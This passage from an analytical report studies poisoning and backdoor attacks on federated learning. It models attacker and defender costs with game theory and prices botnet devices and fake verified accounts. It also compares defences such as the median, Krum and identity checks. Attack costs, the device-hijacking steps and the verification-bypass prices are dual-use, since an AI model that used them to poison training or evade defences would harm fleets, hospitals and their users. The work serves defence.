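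The attack teaches the shared model to accept false messages that carry certain alterations. Sagduyu and colleagues define its success as the share of such messages that the model takes for genuine. The filter looks for training messages that have the label "genuine" but resemble false ones. It scores each message on five signs:

- Its features are closer to those of a typical false message than to those of a typical genuine one.
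- Several of its features have values that are extreme even among false messages.
- Many of the 11 messages most similar to it have the label "false".
- The model does badly at predicting its label.
- The data contain near-identical copies of it.

The filter adds up the five scores, with the most weight on the first two. It changes the labels of the most suspicious messages to "false" and deletes some of the others. Each vehicle does this once, before training begins.

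Each vehicle has to run this filter itself, including the compromised ones, because the central server never receives the training data. The filter therefore only works against an attacker who can alter a vehicle's data but can't tamper with its software.

The filter kept attack success low. Without it, attacks succeeded more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew. The filter made little difference to accuracy on ordinary messages.

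*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of two other attacks on the same dataset. In the first, the attacker relabelled false training messages as "genuine". When the attacker relabelled every false message at 25, 47 or 70 vehicles, the shared model accepted 56%, 70% or 84% of false messages. The second, a backdoor attack, succeeded about 20% of the time with ten compromised vehicles and 90% with 70. Two simple filters, one for each attack, improved the detection of false messages by an average of 23% and 38%.

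### The payoff table

The attack succeeds at rate r_A without the filter and r_D with it, so the benefit of defence is Δ = r_A − r_D. The attacker spends C_A on the attack, and the defender spends C_D on running the filter. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | −r_D − C_D, r_D − C_A | −C_D, 0 |
| No filter | −r_A, r_A − C_A | 0, 0 |

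Sagduyu and colleagues describe the defender's reward as the reduction in attack success, but the payoffs in their table subtract the success that remains. Both versions lead to the same choices, because under attack the filter improves the defender's payoff by Δ − C_D either way. The payoffs differ in size, however, and the table's version is the right one, because if the reward were the reduction, a defender with a good filter would be better off under attack than left alone.

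### The four regimes

If the attacker attacks, the defender should filter when C_D is below Δ. If the attacker stays away, the defender should save the money. Attacking pays against a filter when C_A is below r_D, and against an unfiltered system when C_A is below r_A. These conditions produce four regimes:

- **Attacked despite the filter.** If C_A is below r_D and C_D is below Δ, the attack pays even against the filter, and the filter is still worth its cost. The defender gets −r_D − C_D.
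- **Attacked without a filter.** If C_A is below r_A and C_D is above Δ, the filter costs more than it saves, so the defender accepts the damage. It gets −r_A.
- **No attack and no filter.** If C_A is above r_A, attacking doesn't pay even when nothing stands in the way. The defender gets 0.
- **Mixed.** If C_A lies between r_D and r_A, and C_D is below Δ, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides choose at random.

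On a graph with C_A on the horizontal axis and C_D on the vertical axis, the boundaries are vertical lines at r_D and r_A and a horizontal line at Δ. The mixed regime is a square with sides of length Δ.

In the mixed regime, the attacker attacks with probability p_A and the defender filters with probability p_D. Each side has to choose its probability so that the other is indifferent between its two options.

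1. The defender gets −p_A × r_D − C_D with the filter and −p_A × r_A without it. These are equal when p_A × Δ = C_D, so p_A = C_D/Δ.
2. An attack succeeds with average probability r_A − p_D × Δ. The attacker is indifferent when this equals C_A, so p_D = (r_A − C_A)/Δ.
3. The attacker's payoff is therefore 0. The defender gets the same payoff with and without the filter, and without it that payoff is −p_A × r_A, or −C_D × r_A/Δ.

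Take r_A = 0.6, r_D = 0.1, C_A = 0.3 and C_D = 0.1, so that Δ = 0.5.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.1, 0 |
| No filter | −0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

The attacker attacks with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the defender filters with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The defender's payoff is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12.

At these odds, the defender gains nothing on average from running the filter on any given occasion. Having the filter available is still very valuable, because it cuts the attack frequency from 100% to 20%. Without it, the defender's payoff would be −0.6.

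C_D/Δ is also the break-even attack frequency outside the game, when attacks come at a fixed rate whatever the defender does, for example because the attacker never finds out about the filter. The defender should then always filter if that rate is above C_D/Δ and never filter if it is below, which is the marginal test from the first section.

### Which cost changes whose behaviour

The attack frequency, C_D/Δ, does not depend on the cost of attacking. If C_A rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example, the attacker still attacks 20% of the time. The defender filters 20% of the time instead of 60%, because less filtering is now enough to make attacking unprofitable. The defender's payoff stays at −0.12 until C_A reaches 0.6 and the attacks stop.

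A filter with a lower C_D has the opposite effect. If C_D falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the defender still filters 60% of the time, but the attack frequency halves to 10% and the defender's loss halves to 0.06. A lower C_D makes the filter worth running even when attacks are rare, so the attacker has to attack less often to keep the defender from filtering every time.

Sagduyu and colleagues reported that a higher defence cost leads to more attacks in the 2023 admission game, but this holds only for some accuracies. In the mixed regime of the filter game, a higher defence cost always leads to more attacks. The games differ because a filter is worth more when attacks are common, while an extra client is usually worth less.

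Tsebelis found the same pattern in the game between criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the standard formulas. An inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r for catching a criminal. A criminal gains g from the crime and loses p if caught. In equilibrium, the crime rate is k/r and the inspection rate is g/p.

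The filter game has the same structure, with C_D as k and the profit from an unfiltered attack, r_A − C_A, as g. But Δ is both r and p, because the filter reduces the attacker's success and the defender's loss by the same amount. Improving the filter is therefore like raising the inspector's reward and the criminal's penalty together. In the example, a perfect filter (r_D = 0) would lower the attack frequency from 20% to about 17% and the filtering frequency from 60% to 50%.

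Strangely, the defender can also do slightly better when the unfiltered attack gets stronger. If r_A rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while r_D stays at 0.1, the defender's payoff improves from −0.12 to about −0.114. The filter now prevents more damage per attack, so attacks have to be rarer to leave the defender indifferent between running it and not. This only holds within the mixed regime. If the filter were not worth running at all, a stronger attack would do more damage.

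Real attackers and defenders may not calculate equilibrium odds. Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. In their model of very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium without settling. In small populations, chance eventually wipes out either crime or law-abiding behaviour, and high penalties make it more likely that crime disappears. Very light penalties, close to the gain from crime, also suppressed crime, while intermediate penalties suppressed it least. A single fleet facing a single attacker is a different situation, but these results give reason to doubt that the equilibrium formulas predict what will happen after costs change.

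### Does the filter shift the game towards no attack?

Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that a larger Δ shifts the system towards no attack. They also report that as more vehicles are compromised, Δ grows but the no-attack region shrinks. These findings can both hold because Δ can grow for two reasons, only one of which reduces attacks.

Attacks never happen once C_A reaches r_A. This threshold does not depend on r_D or Δ, so no filter, however good, can lower it. Compromising more vehicles raises r_A, so C_A must be higher to prevent attacks.

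The filter can reduce attacks in the mixed region. To measure the overall effect, Sagduyu and colleagues compute areas on the graph of costs, dividing the mixed region between attack and no attack according to their equilibrium probabilities. If both costs range from 0 to 1, an attacker facing no filter attacks whenever C_A is below r_A, which covers a share r_A of the graph. With the filter, the attack frequency in the mixed region rises evenly from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top and averages one half. The region is a square of area Δ², so the share with attacks falls to r_A − Δ²/2.

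| Case | r_A | r_D | Share with attacks, no filter available | Share with attacks, filter available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 47.5% |
| Better filter | 0.6 | 0 | 60% | 42% |
| More vehicles compromised | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80% | 55.5% |

The claim is correct when Δ grows because the filter gets better, since attacks then take up less of the graph. It is wrong when Δ grows because the attacker controls more vehicles. The filter then prevents attacks in 24.5% of the graph instead of 12.5%, but attacks still take up more of the graph than before.

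The areas are also a poor guide to how likely attacks are in practice. They give equal weight to every combination of costs, and their size depends on the maximum costs chosen for the graph. If most real attackers had costs well below r_D, the filter would deter very few of them.

### Announcing how often the filter runs

So far, both sides have chosen at the same time. A defender who can publicly commit to a filtering rate does better, as the server did in the admission game. In the filter game, the defender does better even if it commits to the same rate it was already using.

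Suppose the defender in the example announces that it will filter 60% of the time, the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium. An attack would then succeed with average probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3, which equals its cost, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking. If the defender filters very slightly more often, an attack makes a loss and the attacker stays away. The defender's only loss is then the cost of the filter, about 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, compared with 0.12 in the mixed equilibrium.

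In general, an attack comes with probability C_D/Δ if the defender makes no commitment. At the equilibrium filtering rate, it succeeds with average probability C_A. Commitment removes these attacks, so it saves the defender C_D × C_A/Δ. In the example, that is 0.1 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.06.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this result for a general class of two-by-two games between an inspector and someone who may break the rules. The inspector commits to the same inspection rate as in the simultaneous game, the other side obeys the rules, and the inspector's payoff rises while the other side's stays the same. The mixed regime of the filter game meets the conditions of the proof.

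Commitment also makes it worthwhile for the defender to raise the cost of attacking. The table uses the values from the example and varies only C_A.

| C_A | How often the defender filters | Payoff without commitment | Payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | always | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 80% | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 60% | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 20% | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | never | 0 | 0 |

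Raising C_A from 0.2 to 0.5 saves the defender 0.06 if it can commit to a filtering policy, and nothing if it can't. The saving arises because a committed defender can deter the attacker with less filtering when C_A is higher. A defender considering ways to raise C_A should therefore first check whether it can make its filtering policy believable.

Commitment can make a filter worth running even if it fails the marginal test. Suppose the filter costs 0.7, more than the 0.5 by which it reduces attack success. Without commitment, the defender leaves it off and loses 0.6 to an attack that is sure to come. If the defender commits to filtering 60% of the time, the expected cost is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the attacker does not attack. For these values of r_A, r_D and C_A, commitment is worthwhile up to a filter cost of 1.0, twice the limit in the game without commitment.

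Committing to run the filter every time is simpler and easier to verify than a policy that decides at random when to filter. It costs 0.10 in the original example, which is worse than 0.06 but better than 0.12. In the mixed regime, publicly committing to always filter costs C_D, while the equilibrium without commitment costs C_D × r_A/Δ. Since Δ cannot exceed r_A, the public commitment is never worse, and it is strictly better unless the filter is perfect.

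As in the admission game, the attacker has reason to doubt the announcement. The inspector in von Stengel's model avoids this problem by using a randomising device whose odds others can verify. A fleet operator would need a similar device. The operator would also have to keep each draw secret until it was too late for the attacker to respond, because an attacker who knew which training runs had no filter would attack those.

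Without such proof, the attacker can learn the filtering rate only by attacking, much as the attacker in *StratFL* estimates how much the server trusts its clients. The filtering rate therefore does not prevent the first attacks.

### Waiting for the attack

A defender who could detect an attack before deciding whether to filter would do better still. In the mixed regime, it would filter whenever an attack came, because C_D is below Δ. The attacker would expect this and would not attack, because C_A is above r_D. The defender would then never run the filter, and its payoff would be 0 instead of −0.06.

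Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, found a similar advantage in law enforcement when catching an offender also repairs some of the harm, for example by recovering stolen goods. In their model, the authorities choose how hard to investigate and offenders choose how much harm to do. The authorities do better moving first or second than moving at the same time as the offender. Moving second is better when penalties are low, because offenders then respond little to announced enforcement.

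A federation can wait to run the filter only if it has a cheaper way to detect the attack, and one fast enough to prevent the damage. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack in the 2026 paper. The filter may be the only way to detect the attack, in which case the defender has to run it before knowing whether it was needed.

### What the payoffs leave out

The defender's payoff in the filter game is never above zero because the game counts only losses. Zero is the payoff when the federation works normally, with no attack and no filter. A payoff of −0.12 therefore doesn't mean the defender should shut the federation down. To apply the total test, the defender has to add to this payoff the federation's value, net of running costs and relative to the best alternative. The example passes the test if that value is at least 0.12 without commitment or 0.06 with it.

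The vehicles could instead each train alone. In the experiments by Demir and colleagues, federated learning improved average accuracy by about 12 percentage points when nobody attacked. When an attacker flipped all the training labels at 25 of the most accurate vehicles, the federation's accuracy fell to 73.8%, still above the 68.1% accuracy of vehicles that trained alone. With 47 such vehicles attacked, it fell to 66.2%. This comparison favours training alone, because nobody had attacked the vehicles behind the 68.1% figure. Even so, an undefended federation can lose most or all of its advantage. The 12 points are not directly comparable with the 0.12 in the example, because accuracy is measured on all messages and attack success only on false ones.

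The game also treats attack success as money and gives it the same value for both sides. In practice, a false safety message might cause a crash that harms the victims far more than it benefits the attacker. The formulas still work if each side's cost is divided by what that side has at stake. Suppose a fully successful attack costs the defender $1 million and is worth $100,000 to the attacker. A filter that costs $100,000 then has C_D = 0.1, and an attack that costs $30,000 has C_A = 0.3, as in the example. Dividing both costs by $1 million would give C_A = 0.03, which is below r_D, so the defender would wrongly conclude that the attacker will attack even if the filter is always on.

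C_D should include any loss of accuracy the filter causes when nobody attacks. Sagduyu and colleagues leave this out because their filter barely reduces ordinary accuracy, but some filters reduce it more.

The attacker's gain should also exclude false messages that the model would have accepted without poisoning. In the experiments by Demir and colleagues, a vehicle that trained alone accepted 23% of false messages without poisoning. If an unpoisoned model accepted 5% of the altered messages in the example, an unfiltered attack would add 0.55 instead of 0.6, and attacks would stop at a C_A of 0.55. Δ would stay the same, because the 5% is part of both r_A and r_D. The correction matters most near the boundaries between regimes, where a small error in the attacker's gain changes whether the defender should expect attacks.

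The results depend most on the assumption that an attack costs the same no matter how many vehicles it involves. The filter game fixes the number of compromised vehicles in advance, and only the success rates depend on it. If the attacker could choose the number at no extra cost, it would compromise as many vehicles as possible.

Which attacks are profitable depends on whether the attacker pays a fixed cost or pays for each vehicle. The backdoor attack by Demir and colleagues succeeded about 20% of the time with ten vehicles and 90% with 70. If a successful attack is worth 1 and any attack costs 0.5, using ten vehicles loses money and using 70 yields an expected profit of 0.4. If each vehicle costs 0.015 instead, ten vehicles cost 0.15 and yield an expected profit of about 0.05, while 70 cost 1.05 and lose money. A fixed cost is realistic for an attacker who has found one software flaw that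 works on every vehicle. An attacker who has to break into vehicles one by one, or buy them, pays for each.

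## What it costs an attacker to control enough clients

An attacker can buy devices, hijack other people's devices, or create fake clients that exist only as accounts. Passing the phone check for a fake online account costs about ten cents on some platforms, a cheap device costs about $25, and taking over a bank or hospital costs far more.

A rational attacker takes the cheapest route that works, so c_A is the lowest of these prices. A defence that makes one route more expensive helps only until another route becomes the cheapest.

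### The 2021 estimate

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) asked how many clients an attacker could realistically control in a large commercial federation. One of their examples was Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which had about a billion installations. Earlier papers on attacks had assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, which for Gboard would mean about 250 million phones.

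They list what a real attacker would have to do:

- It has to buy devices at about $25 each and break their security, pay for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build a botnet by compromising a popular app.
- It has to hide from antivirus software and from Android's own checks for tampering.
- It may need skilled engineers to work out how the app trains its model, and to update the malicious code whenever the app changes.

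Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires full control of each device. These limits are expert judgements based on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of compromised devices.

For a federation with a billion clients, the purchase price alone would be:

| | Share of clients | Devices | Cost at $25 each |
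|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning, 2021 limit | 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| Data poisoning, 2021 limit | 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| Assumption in earlier attack papers | 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion |

Shejwalkar and colleagues then measured the damage at the two realistic limits, with a server that used plain averaging:

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
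|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures give a rough price for lowering a model's accuracy. If a keyboard model lost as much accuracy as the character model, the attacker would spend $2.5 million for a drop of ten percentage points, or $250,000 per point. Data poisoning would cost $12.5 million per point. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be a rival company, since a loss of a few points can matter commercially and is hard for the victim to notice. The rival would attack only if each point of lost accuracy was worth more to it than these prices.

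At the break-even value of $250,000 per point, 100 points are worth $25 million, so a $25 device has a c_A of one millionth. The earlier admission example used values of 0.1 to 0.3, which suited a game with two clients. In a federation of phones, c_A per client is tiny, and the attack is expensive only because it needs so many clients.

### How far to trust the accuracy figures

The paper's numbers for FEMNIST are inconsistent. Its introduction gives the figures in the table, but its results section reports a loss of about two points from model poisoning and five from data poisoning, starting from 82.3%. With those losses, a point would cost $1.25 million through model poisoning and $5 million through data poisoning. Model poisoning is cheaper under both sets of figures, but its cost per point differs by a factor of five between them.

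The model-poisoning figures for the other two tasks are hard to interpret. The photograph federation had 1,000 clients and the shopping federation had 5,000, so 0.01% of either is less than one client.

A bigger problem is that Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds, which makes 25,000 picks. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server picks a malicious client 2.5 times on average during training, and the chance that it picks at least one is about 92%. With plain averaging, a single manipulated update can be large enough to ruin the model. If that happens late in training, the highest accuracy hardly changes.

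The reported figures are about right for a server that tests the model after every round, because it could go back to the last good version. Without those tests, a server could end up with a much worse model than 73.4% suggests.

The data-poisoning figures probably overstate the danger. Each malicious FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 mislabelled samples, while an honest client had about 20. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited malicious clients to 100 times the average amount of data, the damage was negligible even with 10% of clients malicious. A simple limit on the size of each update (compared with other rules in the next section) also kept the loss from both kinds of attack below one point at realistic shares of malicious clients. With that limit, an attacker would pay more than $2.5 million per point for model poisoning, at least ten times as much as in the first calculation.

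### More profitable uses for the same devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that an attacker with this much access would usually have better uses for it, such as stealing passwords, committing advertising or bank fraud, or demanding ransoms. To make the app misbehave, the attacker could alter it on the hijacked phones without touching the shared model.

The cost of an attack includes the profit the attacker gives up. Suppose an attacker controls 100,000 phones and could earn $5 from each through fraud. Using them for poisoning instead adds $500,000 to C_A, even if the attacker got the phones for free.

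Recent botnets fit this argument. Kimwolf, which appeared in 2025, infected about two million devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that its operators made money by installing apps, selling victims' internet bandwidth and selling attacks that knock websites offline. According to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), over 96% of the commands sent to the devices turned them into relays for other people's internet traffic.

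But poisoning doesn't have to replace these uses. A device that relays traffic could probably also take part in training, and the attacker would then give up little and mainly run a higher risk of discovery. The argument also depends on the attacker wanting money, so it has little bearing on a government or a rival that wants to damage one particular service.

An attacker can also rent infected devices. The U.S. Justice Department described a group of botnets that had infected more than three million devices by March 2026 and whose operators sold access to other criminals. The rent should roughly match what the devices would earn in other uses, so an attacker who rents them pays for the forgone profit directly.

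### Are the 2021 limits still realistic?

Two million devices would be 0.2% of a federation with a billion clients, which is twice the 2021 limit for data poisoning and 20 times the limit for model poisoning. In a federation with 100 million clients, they would be 2%.

This comparison only makes sense if the hijacked devices are clients of the federation, and most of Kimwolf's could not be clients of a keyboard app. Two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security, which sell for $40 to $400. The botnets in the Justice Department's case, whose infrastructure authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany took down in March, consisted of equipment such as routers and web cameras (Krebs on Security, 2026). A federation of phones with up-to-date software is much harder to infiltrate on this scale than one that trains on cheap TV boxes, which would be highly vulnerable.

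Counts of infected devices also overstate how many could take part in any one round. XLab, a Chinese security company quoted by Krebs on Security, noted that owners switch their boxes off at night and that the boxes are spread over many time zones. XLab saw 2.7 million IP addresses but estimated about 1.8 million devices, because home IP addresses change.

But a takedown may not protect a federation for long. After one earlier takedown, Kimwolf's operators rebuilt the botnet from almost no devices to two million in a couple of days. Once they had found a weakness that millions of devices shared, each additional device cost them almost nothing, as in the fixed-cost case of the filter game.

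### The reply from 2026

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real federations, but they accept that coordinating a large botnet is impractical. They say a successful attack typically needs about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a federation of a million, and that traffic between the devices could give the attack away.

Their attacker therefore doesn't coordinate the infected devices. Malware spreads to many devices, and each one prepares its own harmful updates using only its own data and the shared models it receives from the server. It doesn't communicate with other infected devices and has no information about which filter the server runs.

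One simulation had 10,000 clients, of which the server picked 1% per round. When 20% of clients were malicious and the server used plain averaging, accuracy on shopping records fell from 75.1% to 4.4%. The attack also defeated most of the filters that Mouri and colleagues tried. The main exception was FLTrust, in which the server compares each update with one that it computes from a small trusted dataset. With FLTrust, accuracy fell by only about three points in the same simulation.

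Mouri and colleagues varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%, so their experiments don't show what happens at the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Even 1% is 100 times the 2021 limit for model poisoning. The two groups disagree mostly about how many clients an attacker can control. Mouri and colleagues point to real malware campaigns, which prove that silent infection is possible but not that it could reach a fifth of a federation's clients. Attacking without coordination also removes only part of C_A, because the attacker still needs full control of every device. Buying 200,000 of them at $25 each would cost $5 million.

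The two papers also measure damage differently. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, so late damage counts in full. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the accuracy from the best round. Mouri and colleagues could therefore report a far larger loss for the same attack.

Mouri and colleagues are probably right that plain averaging is not enough, but the 2021 paper has better evidence for this. It reports a loss of ten points when attackers control 0.01% of clients, which is large, and its measure does not capture damage late in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging reaches high accuracy when attackers control a realistic share of clients, but they also recommended defences that take little compute, such as limiting update size.

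### Have AI agents made the engineering cheaper?

The engineering team was a large part of the cost that Shejwalkar and colleagues described. The team had to take the app apart, find the training code and repeat the work after each update. AI agents can now do much of this kind of software work, so the engineering has probably become cheaper since 2021. This is an inference, because neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Mouri and colleagues measured what it costs to keep malicious code working in a federation, with or without AI.

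Saving on engineering would matter less in a larger attack, because engineering is a fixed cost while the cost of devices rises with their number. Suppose a team costs $1 million a year, AI agents cut this to $100,000, and the attacker needs 0.01% of clients at $25 per device. The two engineering figures are made up, but the other two are not.

| Clients in the federation | Devices needed | Cost of devices | Total with a full team | Total with AI agents |
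|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,500,000 | $2,600,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | $2,500 | $1,002,500 | $102,500 |

Attacking the larger federation becomes about 25% cheaper, and attacking the smaller one about 90% cheaper. If AI agents have lowered engineering costs this much, mid-sized federations have lost most of their protection, because the devices were never expensive.

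The defender could use the same tools to raise the attacker's costs again, for example by changing the training code more often or looking harder for tampered devices.

### Inventing clients

An attacker may not need devices if the server accepts anyone who registers. Most online services text a code to new users to check that a person is signing up. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell ways around this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of one purchased verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

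University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also depend on the platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

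When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer has to pay for failed attempts too, a list price of $0.26 becomes about $1.24 per working account with the first provider and at most $0.29 with the second.

At $0.26 each, a million accounts would cost $260,000, about a hundredth of the $25 million for a million devices. But these prices are for accounts on social media and shopping sites. To turn an account into a client, the attacker also has to run software that passes for a real device taking part in training. Mouri and colleagues note that emulators make this fairly cheap but that the fake clients may fail the server's verification. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a serious operator already has such checks. They think a company that lets in millions of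 fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning.

A verification costs about 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A federation could therefore have a higher c_A in one country than in another without having done anything to raise it.

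### What happens when Sybil identities get in

Hospitals and banks can also check each member's identity. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested how much this helps. They split 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. From round 10, Sybil identities joined and sent harmful updates.

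Each model's score is its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. Without an attack, the models scored about 0.87 to 0.89.

The most realistic Sybil identities trained on real records with the labels reversed, so their updates looked much like honest ones. Five of them made up a third of participants, and ten made up half:

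| Defence | AUC, one third Sybil | AUC, half Sybil |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Limiting the size of updates | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the extreme values) | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum (keeps the update closest to its neighbours) | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold (trusts similar clients less) | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

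When the attacker controlled one third of the clients, limiting the size of updates worked no better than plain averaging, while the median, the trimmed mean and Krum still resisted the attack. At one half, all of these methods failed, and the resulting models were far worse than guessing.

FoolsGold worked because the Sybil identities all pursued the same goal and sent similar updates. It can fail when the attackers' updates differ from each other more than the honest clients' updates do. Tertulino and colleagues created this situation by having five Sybil identities send meaningless updates, each with different random noise added. FoolsGold then gave the attackers all the weight, and AUC fell to 0.464. Every defence that judged clients only by their updates failed against at least one kind of attack once half the participants were Sybil identities.

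### How an identity check raises c_A, and what it costs

In the system that Tertulino and colleagues built, a trusted authority such as a licensing board checks each hospital's documents and signs a digital credential. A program on a blockchain then registers updates only from hospitals with a valid credential, and the server ignores all others. In the experiments, all 15,785 attempts by Sybil identities to register an update failed. The system rejected these updates without examining their contents, so what they contained made no difference.

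Before the check, a new identity cost the attacker almost nothing because a computer can generate one instantly. With the check, the attacker has to deceive or corrupt the authority. The cost of doing so is the new c_A for an invented hospital, and it depends on how careful the authority is. A failed attempt to register an update is still free, so the check stops Sybil identities but doesn't discourage anyone from trying.

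Blockchain fees depend on the network. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assumed, one round with ten hospitals costs about $28 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $0.14 on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of it. One hundred rounds would cost $2,812 on Ethereum or $14 on Arbitrum. The Arbitrum figures leave out a charge for storing data on Ethereum. Market prices also vary widely. At a twentieth of the assumed fee rate, a round on Ethereum would cost $1.41. At the full assumed rate, it would cost about $37 under new fee rules that were already running on an Ethereum test network in October 2026.

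The server requires these fees for every client in every round, so they belong in c_D. They add about $281 per hospital over 100 rounds on Ethereum and about $1.41 on Arbitrum. They exclude the authority's work in checking documents. The delay is small on Arbitrum, where a transaction took about 1.2 seconds to confirm. On the Ethereum test network it took about 10.6 seconds, roughly twice as long as a hospital needed to train its model for one round.

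Most federations could avoid these fees. Tertulino and colleagues point out that the server's operator could exclude Sybil identities just as well, at negligible cost, by checking ordinary digital certificates. The blockchain adds a record of admissions that every hospital can inspect, which is worth paying for only if the hospitals don't trust a single operator to handle admissions.

An identity check for the general public is easier to get around than one for hospitals. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop selling TikTok accounts that have apparently passed China's real-name check. Another shop sells Google Ads accounts with a higher trust level for £5 to €300. Checking the public's identity therefore raises c_A to the price of a verified account, which may be much less than the operator expects.

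The cheapest-route rule also limits what a stricter check can achieve. If a fake client costs $0.26 and a real device costs $25, a check that raises the price of a fake to $25 makes the attack about 100 times more expensive. Raising the price to $100 adds nothing, because the attacker will buy real devices instead. In the admission game, the server's payoff rose only when c_A crossed certain thresholds, so even the hundredfold increase might not benefit the server if it fell short of the next threshold.

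### Genuine members who turn malicious

An identity check does not stop a real client from sending harmful updates. A hijacked phone passes the check because its owner is a real person, and a real hospital passes even if its staff or an intruder has tampered with its data.

Tertulino and colleagues tested this by having the largest hospital reverse its labels. With the identity check and plain averaging, AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.746 on average over three runs. Two runs were practically unharmed, ending at 0.886 and 0.874, but the third ended at 0.480. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, the average AUC was 0.411.

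When the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, an attacker faces mostly legal and organisational obstacles. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely in this setting because members sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally. An outsider would have to break into a member's systems and stay unnoticed throughout training, and a member that cheated would risk prosecution or a claim for breach of contract. But an insider who already has access doesn't need to break in, and an identity check doesn't make the attack any harder for that person.

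Combining the check with the median worked against both threats. AUC stayed at about 0.893 with one or two malicious hospitals, and also when enough Sybil identities tried to join to make up 60% of participants. The check kept the Sybil identities out, so the malicious hospitals remained a minority, as the median requires.

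## What filtering costs when nobody attacks

A server that takes the median of its clients' updates does so in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. In the filter game, the cost of such a defence was a single number, C_D. For a real filter, it has several parts:

- lost accuracy, because the filter discards or shrinks useful updates
- computation on the server
- extra communication
- a trusted dataset, if the filter needs one
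- harm to honest clients that the filter mistakes for attackers

The first and last parts overlap because filtering lowers accuracy mainly by excluding honest clients, so adding the two together would count some of the same loss twice.

When nobody attacks, the largest drawback of filtering is usually lost accuracy. In most of the measurements below, common filters lower accuracy by zero to six percentage points, but the loss can exceed 20 points when clients have very different data. In the example at the end of this section, a filter that lowers accuracy by 2.3 points is worth using if attackers target more than about 3.4% of training runs.

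### Four rules applied to five numbers

Suppose five honest clients propose to change a parameter by 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.2, and the last client has unusual data. The plain average is 1.2. Since nobody is attacking, any difference from 1.2 is an error the filter introduced.

- Median: the middle value is 1.0.
- Trimmed mean: the server decides how many attackers to guard against, here one. It drops that many values from each end and averages the rest, which gives (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.3) / 3 ≈ 1.03.
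- Krum: the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and keeps only the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one suspected attacker, it uses 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours. The update 0.8 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the lowest of the five, so the result is 0.8.
- Norm bounding: the server shrinks every update above a size limit down to that limit, then averages. With a limit of 2.0, the 2.2 becomes 2.0 and the result is 1.16.

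Now suppose an attacker takes over the first client and sends −10 instead of 0.7. The four honest updates average 1.325.

| Rule | Nobody attacks (ideal 1.2) | One attacker (ideal 1.325) |
|---|---|---|
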